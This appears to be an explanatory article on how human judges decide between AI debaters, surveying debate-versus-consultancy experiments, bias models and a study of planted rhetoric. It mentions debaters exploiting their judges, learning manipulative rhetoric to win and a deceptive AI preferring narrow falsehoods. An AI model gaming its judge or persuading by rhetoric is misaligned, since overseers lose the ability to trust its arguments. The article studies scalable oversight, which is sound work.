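# Debiasing techniques for people judging between opposing machine arguments

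## The judging task, and how to tell better judgement from a change of bias

Debiasing techniques for judges of machine arguments are procedures for helping a person decide well between two AI systems that argue opposite sides of a question. The person is the judge, and each AI system is a debater whose job is to win for its side. The judge usually knows less about the question than the debaters do, so length, jargon, a confident tone or the order of speaking can sway her verdict as much as the reasoning does. Some of the remedies researchers have proposed change what the judge sees, by adding the other side's case, drawing the arguments as a diagram, or making them equally long and equally plain. Others change what people do with the arguments, by having the judge write down the strongest point against her present view or having somebody cross-examine the debaters.

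Suppose a town painted a bus lane on its main street, and accidents there fell from 40 to 30 the year after. A councillor wants to know whether the lane made the street safer, so she asks two AI systems to argue opposite sides. One answers yes, in four hundred words about exposure-adjusted incidence and lane discipline, but its whole argument rests on the fall from 40 to 30. The other answers no, in ninety words, saying that accidents fell by a quarter on every large street in town that year, with or without a bus lane, because higher fuel prices reduced traffic. The councillor has no figures for the other streets and no training in statistics, so she has to choose using only the two texts.

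Suppose the second debater has its facts right. Its argument is then sound, meaning its premises are true and properly support its conclusion. The first argument's main premise is also true, but the argument is unsound because accidents would have fallen even without the lane. The first argument's length and vocabulary are surface cues, features that can change a verdict but don't affect soundness.

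People now decide ordinary questions using arguments that AI systems write for them. Giving them both sides may not protect them enough. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that presentation can sway a verdict even when the other side gets to reply. Developers can also train AI systems on these verdicts, rewarding a debater for winning and so making it more likely to argue that way again.

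### The debate proposal and its judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases a training method on human verdicts about debates between machines, with the aim of letting people supervise systems more capable than themselves. In this zero-sum game, two debaters receive a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge needs an instruction in plain language, for example to favour whichever debater said the most useful true thing.

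In their example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, and the judge, who likes warm places, leans towards Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge could have settled on Bali before hearing about the passport, or ruled it out before hearing about the expedited service.

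The exchange follows one line of argument and leaves out beaches, prices and all other considerations that bear on the choice. Irving and colleagues argued that one line is enough if both debaters play well, because each will steer towards the other's weakest point. They supported this with a result from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. With perfect debaters, a judge capable only of quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge in the proof is an algorithm. For human judges, the argument depends on the proposal's explicitly stated assumption that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

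The experiment in the proposal also used a machine judge, an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. The only evidence with human judges came from informal play.

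To save human time, Irving and colleagues added a step in which a model learns to predict the human verdicts and then judges most of the debates itself. Any bias in the human verdicts can pass to this model, and from it to the debaters. Most evidence on how readily debaters find such biases comes from training with AI judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study in which a weaker AI model judged stronger ones, describes exploiting the judge as the default outcome unless the rules restrict the debaters. Word limits prevented this in the study, which tested limits of up to 150 words, but they also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

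Irving and colleagues worried about the human judge from the start, partly because of belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. A year later, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) proposed a research programme to find out whether people are good enough judges. They thought of debate as an amplifier. A judge who drops a bias once somebody exposes it would do better with debaters than alone, while a judge who likes to hear the bias confirmed would get debaters who confirm it. They suspected that a threshold of ability separates the two kinds of judge, but did not know on which side people fall.

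In 2019, AI systems could not hold a real debate, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments with people as the two debaters and the judge. They asked whether debiasing, or formal training such as argument mapping, makes people better judges. They also asked whether restricting debaters to calm, factual statements makes judging easier, and acknowledged that it might make judging harder.

### Right answers and sound arguments

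An experiment on judging needs questions with known answers, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the winning debater was right. Irving and Askell advised starting with questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not. A debate then succeeds if the winner argued for the known truth. Most experiments since have measured success this way. For instance, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people which of two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development was true, let them read a debate about it, and asked again. The share of right answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

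That result concerns judges' answers, and a judge can reach the right answer without recognising the sound argument. The councillor might side with the second debater because she can't stand jargon. Irving and Askell describe a clearer case, a game in which two people see a photograph, one of them lies about whether it shows a cat or a dog, and a judge who can't see it must find the liar. The judge can ask each player to name as many details as possible in fifteen seconds. The honest player lists them easily and the liar stumbles. The judge reaches the right verdict without weighing any argument, and the trick would fail against an AI system that lies fluently.

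A debater can also support the right answer with a bad argument. If the second debater had claimed that bus lanes never affect accidents anywhere, its premise would have been false, but its answer about this street would still have been right. A judge who believed the false claim would be marked fully correct, and if the verdict were used in training, the debater would be rewarded for making that claim.

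Judges' errors also have mixed causes. In one of Irving and Askell's informal trials, a lay judge misunderstood a question in theoretical computer science and so took the liar for the honest debater, who never noticed the misunderstanding. Scored against an answer key, this counts as a failure to tell truth from lies. In the next trial, Irving and Askell let judges ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest debater.

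There is still a case for counting correct answers. Irving and colleagues remark that an amateur watching a game of Go can tell who won but will struggle to tell which moves were mistakes. If both players are strong, the result is good evidence of who plays better. A trainer who wants only correct answers, and who trusts the debaters to expose each other's errors, may be content with that measure. That trust is the weak point, because it assumes bad arguments lose. To test that assumption directly, an experimenter would have to hold the answer fixed and vary the quality of the argument for it, or ask judges to identify the step that fails.

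### A model of the choice

Whichever way a study scores its judges, their verdicts mix the pull of soundness with the pull of surface cues. A simple statistical model keeps the two apart. Call the two sides A and B and write

logit P(choose A) = a + bS·S + bK·K

The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). It is 0 at 50%, about 1.10 at 75% and about −1.10 at 25%. S is +1 if A is the sound side and −1 if B is. K is +1 if A has the surface cue, here greater length, and −1 if B has it. The constant a captures any leaning towards A that doesn't depend on what A argues, which might arise if A always spoke first. The coefficients bS and bK measure how strongly soundness and length influence the verdict. In practice most researchers can set S only from the answer key, in which case bS measures the influence of the correct answer, as a proxy for that of soundness.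 Liu and colleagues analysed debates with planted rhetoric using a closely related model, with a signed term for the cue and none for correctness.

A technique improves judgement if bS rises. If only bK falls, the technique has removed a cue. If bK falls and another cue's coefficient rises, the technique has shifted the bias to that cue.

Suppose that judges are right 75% of the time when the longer side is sound and 45% of the time when it is unsound. With equal numbers of both kinds of debate, they are right 60% of the time overall. If a is 0, then bS + bK = logit(0.75) = 1.10 when soundness and length favour the same side, and bS − bK = logit(0.45) = −0.20 when they favour opposite sides. So bS is 0.45 and bK is 0.65, and length influences these judges more than soundness does. They would pick the long text about the bus lane over the short one 55% of the time.

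The table shows what different techniques would do to such judges.

| Situation | bS | bK | Right when the cue is on the sound side | Right when the cue is on the unsound side | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No technique | 0.45 | 0.65 (length) | 75% | 45% | 60% |
| Length cue removed | 0.45 | 0 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Length cue removed, jargon takes over | 0.45 | 0.65 (jargon) | 75% | 45% | 60% |
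| bS doubled, length cue still present | 0.90 | 0.65 (length) | 82% | 56% | 69% |
| bS doubled, length cue removed | 0.90 | 0 | 71% | 71% | 71% |

Removing the length cue raises mean accuracy by only about one point, because the cue helped in half of the debates and hurt by nearly the same amount in the other half. Without the cue, a judge is fairer to the shorter argument but hardly any better at finding the sound one. If the judge then relies on jargon instead of length, mean accuracy returns to 60%, and a researcher who recorded only the length of each argument would report that the bias had been cured. Accuracy improves by a large amount only when bS is larger.

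A rise in bS has to be interpreted together with bK, because a technique that makes judges more consistent without changing what they attend to increases both coefficients in proportion. Doubling both gives 90% right answers when the sound argument is longer and 40% when it is shorter. The mean rises to 65%, but the judges are easier to mislead with a long argument than before.

All of these figures assume that the longer side is sound in half the debates. If it is sound in four out of five, as could easily happen if true answers give a debater more to write about, the same judges, with the same coefficients, are right 69% of the time. Making the two sides equal in length lowers their accuracy to 61%, so a sensible measure looks harmful. If the longer side is sound in only one debate out of five, their accuracy starts at 51%, and the same measure appears to improve their judgement by ten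 percentage points. An experimenter can avoid both false impressions by giving each cue to the sound side and the unsound side equally often.

### Ratings of single arguments

A judge who must pick a winner may pick the same one even after coming to distrust both debaters equally. To detect this distrust, researchers have judges accept or reject arguments one at a time. They use two measures from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with the problem of picking out faint signals from noise.

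Let H be the share of sound arguments that judges accept and F the share of unsound arguments that they accept. The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle: z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The first quantity, d' (read "d prime"), measures discrimination, or how well judges separate sound from unsound arguments. It is 0 when they accept both equally often. The second, c, measures their general leaning, and is negative if they tend to accept arguments and positive if they tend to reject them. The two measures fully separate discrimination from leaning only if the apparent strengths of sound and unsound arguments follow two normal curves of equal width.

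Suppose that judges at first accept 80% of sound arguments and 60% of unsound ones, and that after a warning about manipulative rhetoric they accept 60% and 37%. The 23-point fall in acceptance of unsound arguments would, on its own, make the warning look successful. But the judges are no better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones, since d' is about 0.59 both before the warning (0.84 − 0.25) and after it (0.25 + 0.33, with both terms rounded). They simply accept fewer arguments of both kinds, which moves c from −0.55 to +0.04. This is a scepticism effect, which research on jurors distinguishes from real sensitivity to quality. It can't be detected from accuracy alone. With equal numbers of sound and unsound arguments, the share of correct decisions rises slightly, from 60% to 61.5%.

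If acceptance of sound arguments had stayed at 80% while acceptance of unsound ones fell to 37%, d' would have doubled to 1.17. For comparison, *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) reports d' values of 1.10 and 1.36 for people telling human answers from those of the AI model GPT-4. That test had two options, so c measured a lean towards one of them, much like the constant a in the choice model. The people showed no measurable lean.

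Data on advice from AI systems show how much accuracy and discrimination can differ. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin lesions to spotting deepfakes. When the AI system disagreed with a person and was right, the person took its advice 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, the person kept the correct answer 80% of the time and took the advice the other 20%. Putting these averages into the formulas gives a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, which indicate weak discrimination and a strong reluctance to change one's mind. Berger and colleagues likewise concluded that people discriminate too poorly and rely on advice too little.

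These disagreements made up about a third of all cases, and the AI system was right in most of them (21% of all cases, against 13% where it was wrong). People ended up correct in about 52% of the disagreements. If they had accepted all of the system's advice without examining it, their accuracy would have risen to 62%, but their discrimination between right and wrong advice would have fallen to zero.

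Some training does improve discrimination, at least with pictures. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a course that showed analysts 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones. That imbalance could have taught them just to answer "AI-generated" more often, so the researchers checked for a change of bias. Discrimination (d') rose by 0.36, while bias (c) moved by 0.12 towards answering "AI-generated", a shift too small to tell from chance. This doesn't show that training would improve judgement of arguments, which have no visual flaws to look for, but the same check would work for them.

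If a judge accepts all five sound arguments in a short test, H is 1 and z(1) is infinite, so d' can't be calculated. The usual correction, written out in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds half a case to the number accepted and one case to the total, so five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. With so few arguments per judge, the correction noticeably changes d', so short tests are weak evidence about individual judges.

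### How many judges a study needs

Small studies say little about groups either. Suppose that a technique really does raise the share of right verdicts from 60% to 68%. That would be a large effect: in the example above, even with the length cue gone, bS would have to grow by two thirds. A researcher compares one group of judges with the technique to another without it, takes one verdict from each person, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the study's power) at the customary 5% threshold for false alarms. The number of judges in each group is roughly

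n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.68 × 0.32) / (0.68 − 0.60)² ≈ 560

or more than 1,100 people in all. With 100 in each group the chance of detecting the effect drops to about one in five. The lucky studies that do detect it will exaggerate, because at that size only a difference of 13 points or more passes the threshold, and the true difference is 8.

Carro and colleagues ran one of the larger experiments with human judges, dividing 507 participants among five conditions. They had calculated that they needed at least 20 people in each of ten cells, assuming a "medium" effect, which in a plain comparison of two groups would be a gap of about 25 percentage points. In two of the conditions, each judge read a debate and then decided alone. One group answered the question debated, and the other answered a related question on the same topic. Accuracy after the debate differed by 0.8 points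 between the two groups, with a 95% interval from −15.0 to +13.3. Carro and colleagues read the small difference as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. It may, but a gap of ten points in either direction would also fit the data. Liu and colleagues had 369 judges for four kinds of rhetoric, and could establish an effect only for the four kinds combined.

One person's verdicts tend to resemble each other, so asking each judge for several adds less information than the same number of independent verdicts would. Different people's verdicts on the same debate also resemble each other, so having five hundred judges read the same four debates tells us a good deal about those four but much less about debates in general.

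It takes fewer judges to show that a technique reduces the effect of a cue than to show that it improves judgement. In the worked example, the gap between the two kinds of debate is 30 points, and a comparison with about 160 judges per group has 80% power to detect a technique that closes it completely. A study of that size would miss an eight-point gain in correct verdicts about two times out of three.

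## Hearing both sides instead of one

The simplest way to protect a judge from a misleading argument is to show her the opposing one. For example, a 400-word argument about exposure-adjusted incidence is somewhat less convincing to a councillor once she reads that accidents fell on every other street too. Debate always includes an opposing argument, so to measure the effect of hearing one, researchers need a comparison without it. They usually choose consultancy, in which the judge hears one adviser and can usually question it. The experimenter assigns the adviser an answer to defend, and in half the sessions that answer is wrong. Carro and colleagues use consultancy to imitate ordinary training on human feedback, where a person rates a model's answer without an opponent contesting it.

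A judge will be right half the time whether she believes every consultant or none of them. To do better, she has to tell good advice from bad without an opposing argument to compare it with.

### Questions about a text the judge has not read

The first attempts with human judges failed. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one argument for the right answer to a question about it and one for a wrong answer. The judges, who had only enough time to skim the text, did no better with the two arguments than without them, though excerpts selected from the text did help. In a second study, Parrish and colleagues gave each side another turn, and the judges still did no better.

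Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a different result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They kept the human debaters and the hard reading questions but took the text away from the judges, who saw only the debaters' arguments and the short passages they chose to reveal. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy.

Some readers wondered whether this was really a negative result. An author replied in an online discussion that it was positive, and that earlier experiments could easily have missed a real benefit. Their debates had lasted only one or two turns, and a judge who can skim the story has less need of the debaters. Data are also slow to collect, because a single debate between people takes about two hours of their combined time. The reply is reasonable, but the debates got longer at the same time as the judge lost access to the text,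 so the results don't show which change mattered.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Over three rounds, each model argued for its answer, quoted the text and criticised its opponent's arguments. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time when they read a debate. They were also more accurate with debate than with consultancy, whatever minimum level of confidence the researchers required for a verdict to count. Debate also improved the judges' calibration, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to the share of answers they got right.

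The rise from 60% to 88% overstates what the opposing case contributes, because judges who read a debate also see passages from the text, while judges with no help see none of it. The passages alone would presumably have produced some of the 28-point gain, as excerpts did in the first study by Parrish and colleagues. The comparison with consultancy is fairer because a consultant can also quote the text.

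### Why a hidden text favours the truth

In these experiments, software checks each quotation against the hidden text, so the judge knows that the quoted words appear there even though she can't look them up. Debaters can still say whatever they like in their own words.

A judge who hasn't read a story might have to decide why its lighthouse keeper put out his lamp one night. The honest debater says he was hiding a smuggler's boat, and the dishonest one says he was saving oil. The dishonest debater quotes a genuine sentence about the price of oil that winter. The honest one quotes a sentence in which the keeper listens for oars and relights the lamp only when they have passed. The judge can see that the honest debater's quotation fits its answer much more closely. The dishonest debater can't respond by quoting a sentence in which the keeper measures his remaining oil, because the story has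 no such sentence.

Verifying quotations would not have been enough on its own here. In a consultancy, the judge would have seen the verified sentence about the price of oil but not the passage about the oars. In a debate, the opponent supplies the passage that the first speaker left out, and the quotation check stops either debater from making one up. Together, these give the debater defending the correct answer a large advantage, as long as the text settles the question and both debaters have read it.

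Many disputes can't be settled by checking quotations against a text. In the bus lane example, a check would confirm the accident figures cited in favor of the lane, but the opponent would still need data from other streets to expose the flaw. If each debater can cite a real study, the judge can verify that both studies exist but must still decide which one to trust. On a moral question, a debater can prove that a quotation from a philosopher or a hospital's rules is accurate, but that doesn't settle who is right.

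Nobody has yet compared how human judges do on tasks with and without a text hidden from them. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges and found that debate beat consultancy on every task they tried, including mathematics, coding and logic. AI judges who saw a debate also did better than those who answered unaided on the hidden-text questions, but results were mixed on the other tasks.

### Two arguments are easier to judge than one

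Debate would have some advantage over consultancy even if the opponent taught the judge nothing about how to weigh an argument. Signal detection theory gives an estimate of that advantage.

Suppose that a judge's impressions of arguments for right and for wrong answers follow two normal curves of equal width, with centres d' apart. A judge who hears one consultant accepts the answer if her impression lies above the midpoint between the curves. If the consultant is right half the time, then

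P(right verdict in consultancy) = Φ(d'/2)

where Φ is the reverse of z. A judge who hears a debate has two impressions and picks the stronger. The difference between two independent impressions has a mean of d' and a standard deviation of √2, so

P(right verdict in debate) = Φ(d'/√2)

In Michael and colleagues' study, judges were right 74% of the time in consultancy. Since z(0.74) is 0.64, their d' was about 1.29. A judge with that d' who chooses between two arguments should be right Φ(1.29/1.41) = Φ(0.91), or 82% of the time. The study's judges were right 84% of the time when they chose between two arguments.

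So having two arguments to compare would account for about eight of the ten points, even if judges were no better at weighing either one. This estimate is rough because it treats the two impressions as independent, though debaters answer each other, and assumes that judges of a consultant don't lean towards believing or disbelieving it. If they did lean either way, their d' must have been higher than 1.29, and the model would predict more than 82% for debate.

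The verdicts did improve, which is a practical benefit, but a higher score in debate is weak evidence of better discrimination. To test for better discrimination, a researcher could have the same people accept or reject single arguments after judging some debates, and see whether their d' had risen.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Readers of an unfamiliar story have no view to defend, but many people have firm views on COVID-19 and climate change. Rahman and colleagues (2025) chose claims about these two topics and recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs. Each judge assessed several factual claims with help from either two AI advisers arguing opposite sides or one arguing for its assigned side. All the advisers were GPT-4o.

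Judges were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy across the two subjects. On the COVID-19 claims, judges with mainstream beliefs gained 15.2 points and sceptical judges gained 4.7. Human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate. If the two groups were about the same size, their average gain was about ten points, which puts accuracy with consultancy at about 60%. By the formula above, a judge who is right 60% of the time with one adviser should be right 64% of the time with two. The observed gain is larger than the formula predicts from a second argument alone, so the exchange between the advisers may also have helped.

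The sceptical judges had the most bias to correct, but debate helped them less than a third as much as it helped judges with mainstream views. Rahman and colleagues suggest that people with mainstream views benefit especially from seeing competing evidence and counterarguments. Their analysis shows that the difference in gains is uncertain, however. They adjusted for judges' experience with language models and some background characteristics. With a single adviser, the odds of a correct verdict for mainstream judges were 0.70 times those for sceptics (95% interval 0.42 to 1.10). With two advisers, the ratio was 1.10 (0.71 to 1.71).

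The data are consistent with debate making starting beliefs matter less, but also with it having no such effect. In the point estimates, the mainstream judges did worse than the sceptics when they heard one adviser and about as well when they heard a debate, but both intervals include 1, the value for no difference. The interval for the change between formats also includes 1 (odds ratio 1.55, interval 0.87 to 2.74). Rahman and colleagues add that all their judges were English speakers living in the United States, and that a controlled simulation may not predict how debate works in ordinary use.

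### Unfamiliar science without a hidden text

The questions in the experiment by Carro and colleagues covered ten topics. One was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. For each topic, the researchers wrote ten pairs of specific statements, one true and one false, and a broader pair with one correct general view and one mistaken one. They arranged for about half the judges in each condition to start with the mistaken view.

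Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, argued both sides of each debate and also served as the consultant. Neither debater had a text that the judge couldn't see, so the model's advantage over the judge was its knowledge and skill at arguing. Each debater had three turns. Each judge read only one debate, so nothing learned from an earlier one could affect her verdict.

The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple tests). In consultancy it barely changed, going from 51.25% to 48.75%. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate, unlike consultancy, improves accuracy.

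However, the two groups started with different scores. The percentages correspond to 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it, and to 41 out of 80 before the consultancy and 39 after it. More than half of the gain from debate only brought the score up to 50%, the score expected from guessing. If some of the 92 judges were guessing and had been unlucky the first time, guessing again would have raised their score without any debate.

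Carro and colleagues compared each judge's final score with her own earlier score, so they can argue that her earlier knowledge can't explain an improvement. They also balanced the general beliefs in each condition to keep the groups alike, but this didn't equalise the groups' scores on the specific statements. A significant change in one group alongside an insignificant change in another doesn't establish a difference between the two. On final scores alone, debate leads by 8.9 points, with a rough 95% interval from −6 to +24.

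The rest of the experiment makes the result more believable. Two further groups read debates and answered again, then discussed the debates, one group with other people and the other with two AI models. Before the discussions, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in the first group and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the second. Neither rise was significant alone. When these groups are pooled with the original 92 judges, weighted by the group sizes that the percentages imply, accuracy rises from about 48% to 59%. The interval around the final figure runs from roughly 53% to 64%, so people who had read a debate probably did better than chance. They scored about ten points higher than the consultancy group, but because that group had only 80 people, the interval for the difference is still wide, from −2 to +22 points.

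| Experiment with human judges | Without advice | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, hidden text | – | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, hidden text | 60% | lower than debate | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | – | about 60% (inferred) | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues, unfamiliar science | 41% (debate group), 51% (consultancy group) | 49% | 58% |

Without a hidden text, people score far below the 84% and 88% of the reading experiments. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is what one would expect if access to a decisive text accounted for much of the higher scores.

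One rule in the experiment may have made falsehoods easier to spot. Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue in line with a general stance on the topic. For example, a debater with a false statement about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s had to argue as though such aircraft had never existed. They had a good reason for the rule, since models trained to be truthful tend to drift towards the same position in different words, leaving no debate to judge. But a sweeping falsehood is easier to doubt than a narrow one, and an AI system trying to deceive would choose the narrow one. The consultant had to follow the same rule, so the rule can't explain a difference between the two formats, but it may have raised accuracy in both.

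The rule also let the researchers use related questions to test whether judges had learned something about the topic. For example, someone who had read about supersonic policy might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the question asked before the debate and 58.4% on the related one afterwards. The 58.4% was not significantly better than chance (its interval runs from 49% to 67%), which weakens the claim that the benefit carries over to related questions. A judge could also have answered the accident question correctly just by accepting that supersonic airliners had existed, which makes the answer nearly obvious. Knowing that fact would be useful, but it would not make the judge better at weighing the next argument.

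Judges who had read a debate were more often right when they were more confident. Overall, 61.3% of their answers were correct, but among answers given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, the figure was 74.0%. With a cutoff of 85, it was 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the answers remained. A supervisor could act on confident verdicts and send the others for further checks. Judges who began with low confidence seemed to gain about four points more from a debate than confident ones did, but this difference could be due to chance.

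Combining verdicts from more judges improved accuracy more than letting judges discuss the debate. When Carro and colleagues combined individual verdicts into a group vote that gave confident judges more weight, the group's accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In the group that discussed the debate with other people, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

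### When the adviser is usually right

Consultancy is a weak baseline because the experimenter has the adviser argue for the wrong answer in half the sessions. Few people would use an AI system that was wrong that often. If the system is right much more often, a judge can do well by simply accepting its answers, and any technique that makes her think for herself has to make her more accurate than that.

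In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people were right 69% of the time without arguments for both answers and 73% of the time with them. Seeing both cases may have helped, but people would have scored higher by copying the model, which was right 75% of the time on its own.

A model that answers 75 of 100 two-choice questions correctly is hard to beat. A person gains a point whenever she overrules one of its 25 wrong answers and loses one whenever she overrules a right one. Because right answers are three times as common, she has to reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate she rejects right ones to come out ahead. Someone who rejects 37% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones has a d' of about 0.70, well above zero, but still scores 73%. In the experiment, people lost a net six points by disagreeing with the model when they didn't see arguments for both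 answers, and a net two points when they did.

Even the improvement from 69% to 73% is uncertain. The sample-size formula in the previous section implies that a study would need about 2,000 judges per group, each giving one verdict, to have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference.

Debate should not be judged by this comparison alone, because copying the model's answer works while the model is trying to be right, and debate is meant for supervising systems that may not be. A supervisor who fears deliberate deception might accept slightly lower average accuracy to catch more wrong answers. For an ordinary user with a reliable adviser, hearing a skilful case against every correct answer could do more harm than good.

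### What persuaded the judges

None of these studies gives judges sound and unsound arguments for the same answer or estimates how much tone, jargon or apparent confidence affected the verdicts. However, the researchers offer some indirect evidence that judges responded to substance.

Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive, for example by having them write several arguments and keeping the one an AI judge liked best. The models improved more at arguing for correct answers than for incorrect ones, although surface polish should help both equally. Verdicts became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. The effect also held for judges whose preferences were not used to choose the arguments.

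This is the best evidence in the group that having an opponent changes which arguments persuade judges. But it comes from a hidden-text task, where a surface cue could produce the same pattern. If the correct side has more relevant passages to quote, a judge who only counts verified quotations, or prefers the longer ones, will often be right. She would seem to be reading carefully in this experiment, but would lose that accuracy once both sides had plenty to quote.

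Rahman and colleagues had two AI models rate the advisers' texts for persuasion strategies. The most common was pointing to conflicting evidence, which appeared in 67% of debates and 43% to 56% of consultancies. Building rapport, appealing to empathy and telling stories were rare. Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that debate encourages reasoning from evidence. But the ratings only cover what the advisers wrote, and a judge may be impressed by the appearance of evidence without checking whether it supports the claim. Appeals to critical thinking were more common among consultants who defended false claims (20% with sceptical judges and 23% with mainstream ones) than among those who defended true claims (15% with both).

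Carro and colleagues took precautions against two surface cues, the order of the arguments and their length. They had both debaters write at the same time and used each debate in two versions with the order swapped, because an earlier experiment had found that judges can favour the second speaker. They also asked debaters to stay within 100 words a turn, which left less room for one side to win by length. Neither cue is therefore likely to explain much of the rise in accuracy. However, the debaters could still differ in vocabulary, vividness and confidence. If the model wrote more confidently when it was defending something true, a judge could have used its tone to choose the right answer.

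## Detective debates with planted rhetoric

The experiments described so far did not control differences in vocabulary, confidence and quality of reasoning, but Liu and colleagues introduced such differences deliberately. They added rhetoric to one side of a debate, kept the opposing side in place, and measured whether judges moved towards the side with the rhetoric.

### Four mysteries, 68 debates

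The questions came from short detective stories with known solutions. In one, a diamond necklace disappears from a bed during a dinner party. The thief is a guest named Fiona, whose pointed heels leave marks in soft carpet. Suspicion falls on a colonel with large coat pockets, although his coat was hanging in a closet. For each of four stories, one AI debater accused the culprit and another accused the innocent person whom readers on a mystery website had suspected most on balance.

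The judges read six short speeches and never saw the story itself. In the speeches, each side retold the facts, made its accusation and then answered the other side. The debaters could interpret evidence but not invent it.

Each story had one plain debate and 16 altered ones, in which one side used one of four kinds of rhetoric. That side kept returning to an early fact as the standard for everything else (anchoring), reasoned fallaciously, described ordinary facts in technical or legal language (jargon), or argued at greater length (verbosity). The rhetoric supported the true accusation in half of the altered debates and the false one in the other half.

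Liu and colleagues recruited 400 people online and analysed the verdicts of 369. They excluded the rest, mostly for reading implausibly fast. Each person judged one debate and earned a small bonus if they identified the culprit.

The results are limited as evidence about debate because the researchers rewrote only one side's speeches and kept the other side's unchanged from the plain debate. The opponent's reply therefore addresses the case but never points out a fallacy or translates the jargon. Irving and colleagues hoped opponents would do this, and an opponent who did might well weaken the effect.

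### The shift towards the manipulated side

The four kinds of rhetoric moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). A debater trained to win would therefore learn to use them whichever side it was arguing.

Judges found the culprit in 51.5% of the altered debates and 51.4% of the plain ones, so average accuracy does not show this effect. Assuming the two halves of the altered debates had about the same number of judges, accuracy was roughly 60% when the rhetoric supported the truth and 43% when it opposed it.

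Even without planted rhetoric, the judges did about as well as chance. Judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment did far better, but their debaters could search the story for a decisive passage, whereas Liu and colleagues fixed in advance which facts each speech would contain. People who can partly work out the answer from the debate may be harder to sway with rhetoric than Liu and colleagues' judges were.

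The separate estimates all point the same way, but none is statistically significant.

| Rhetoric | Judges | Shift towards the side using it (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 72 | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four | 297 | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Verbosity comes closest to statistical significance (p = 0.052, or 0.209 after correction for four tests). The data don't support ranking the four either, since differences this small between them would easily arise by chance (p = 0.956). The verbosity figure is also an unreliable guide to what length matching could achieve, because the longer speeches contained a second supporting reason as well as more words, and a judge may be right to give weight to an extra reason.

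The fallacy debates are close to a direct test of whether judges respond to soundness. They keep the answer and the facts the same but make one side's reasoning worse, so judges who could recognise unsound reasoning should have moved away from that side. The estimate instead shows a shift toward it, and the interval includes a penalty of at most about four points.

That result is less damaging because the fallacies were not a fair sample. Liu and colleagues showed every altered debate to six AI models and kept it only if the rhetoric moved at least one of them towards the manipulated side and none away from it. Otherwise they generated the debate again. The human judges therefore never saw fallacies clumsy enough to put off any of the AI models.

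This screening affects all four kinds of rhetoric, so the 8.6 points apply to rhetoric picked for its effect. That doesn't necessarily make the figure too high for the purpose, because training would also select rhetoric that worked, with far more attempts and possibly with verdicts from the people it was meant to persuade.

The sample of stories may be a bigger problem, since there were only four and the interval of 2.9 to 14.2 doesn't account for how results would vary with different stories. All four are fiction, written so that a few clues identify the culprit. Scientific disputes can seldom be settled that way, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to them.

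### Who speaks first

Speaking order seemed to matter more than the rhetoric. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the plain debates (75% against 32%), though only 72 people judged those.

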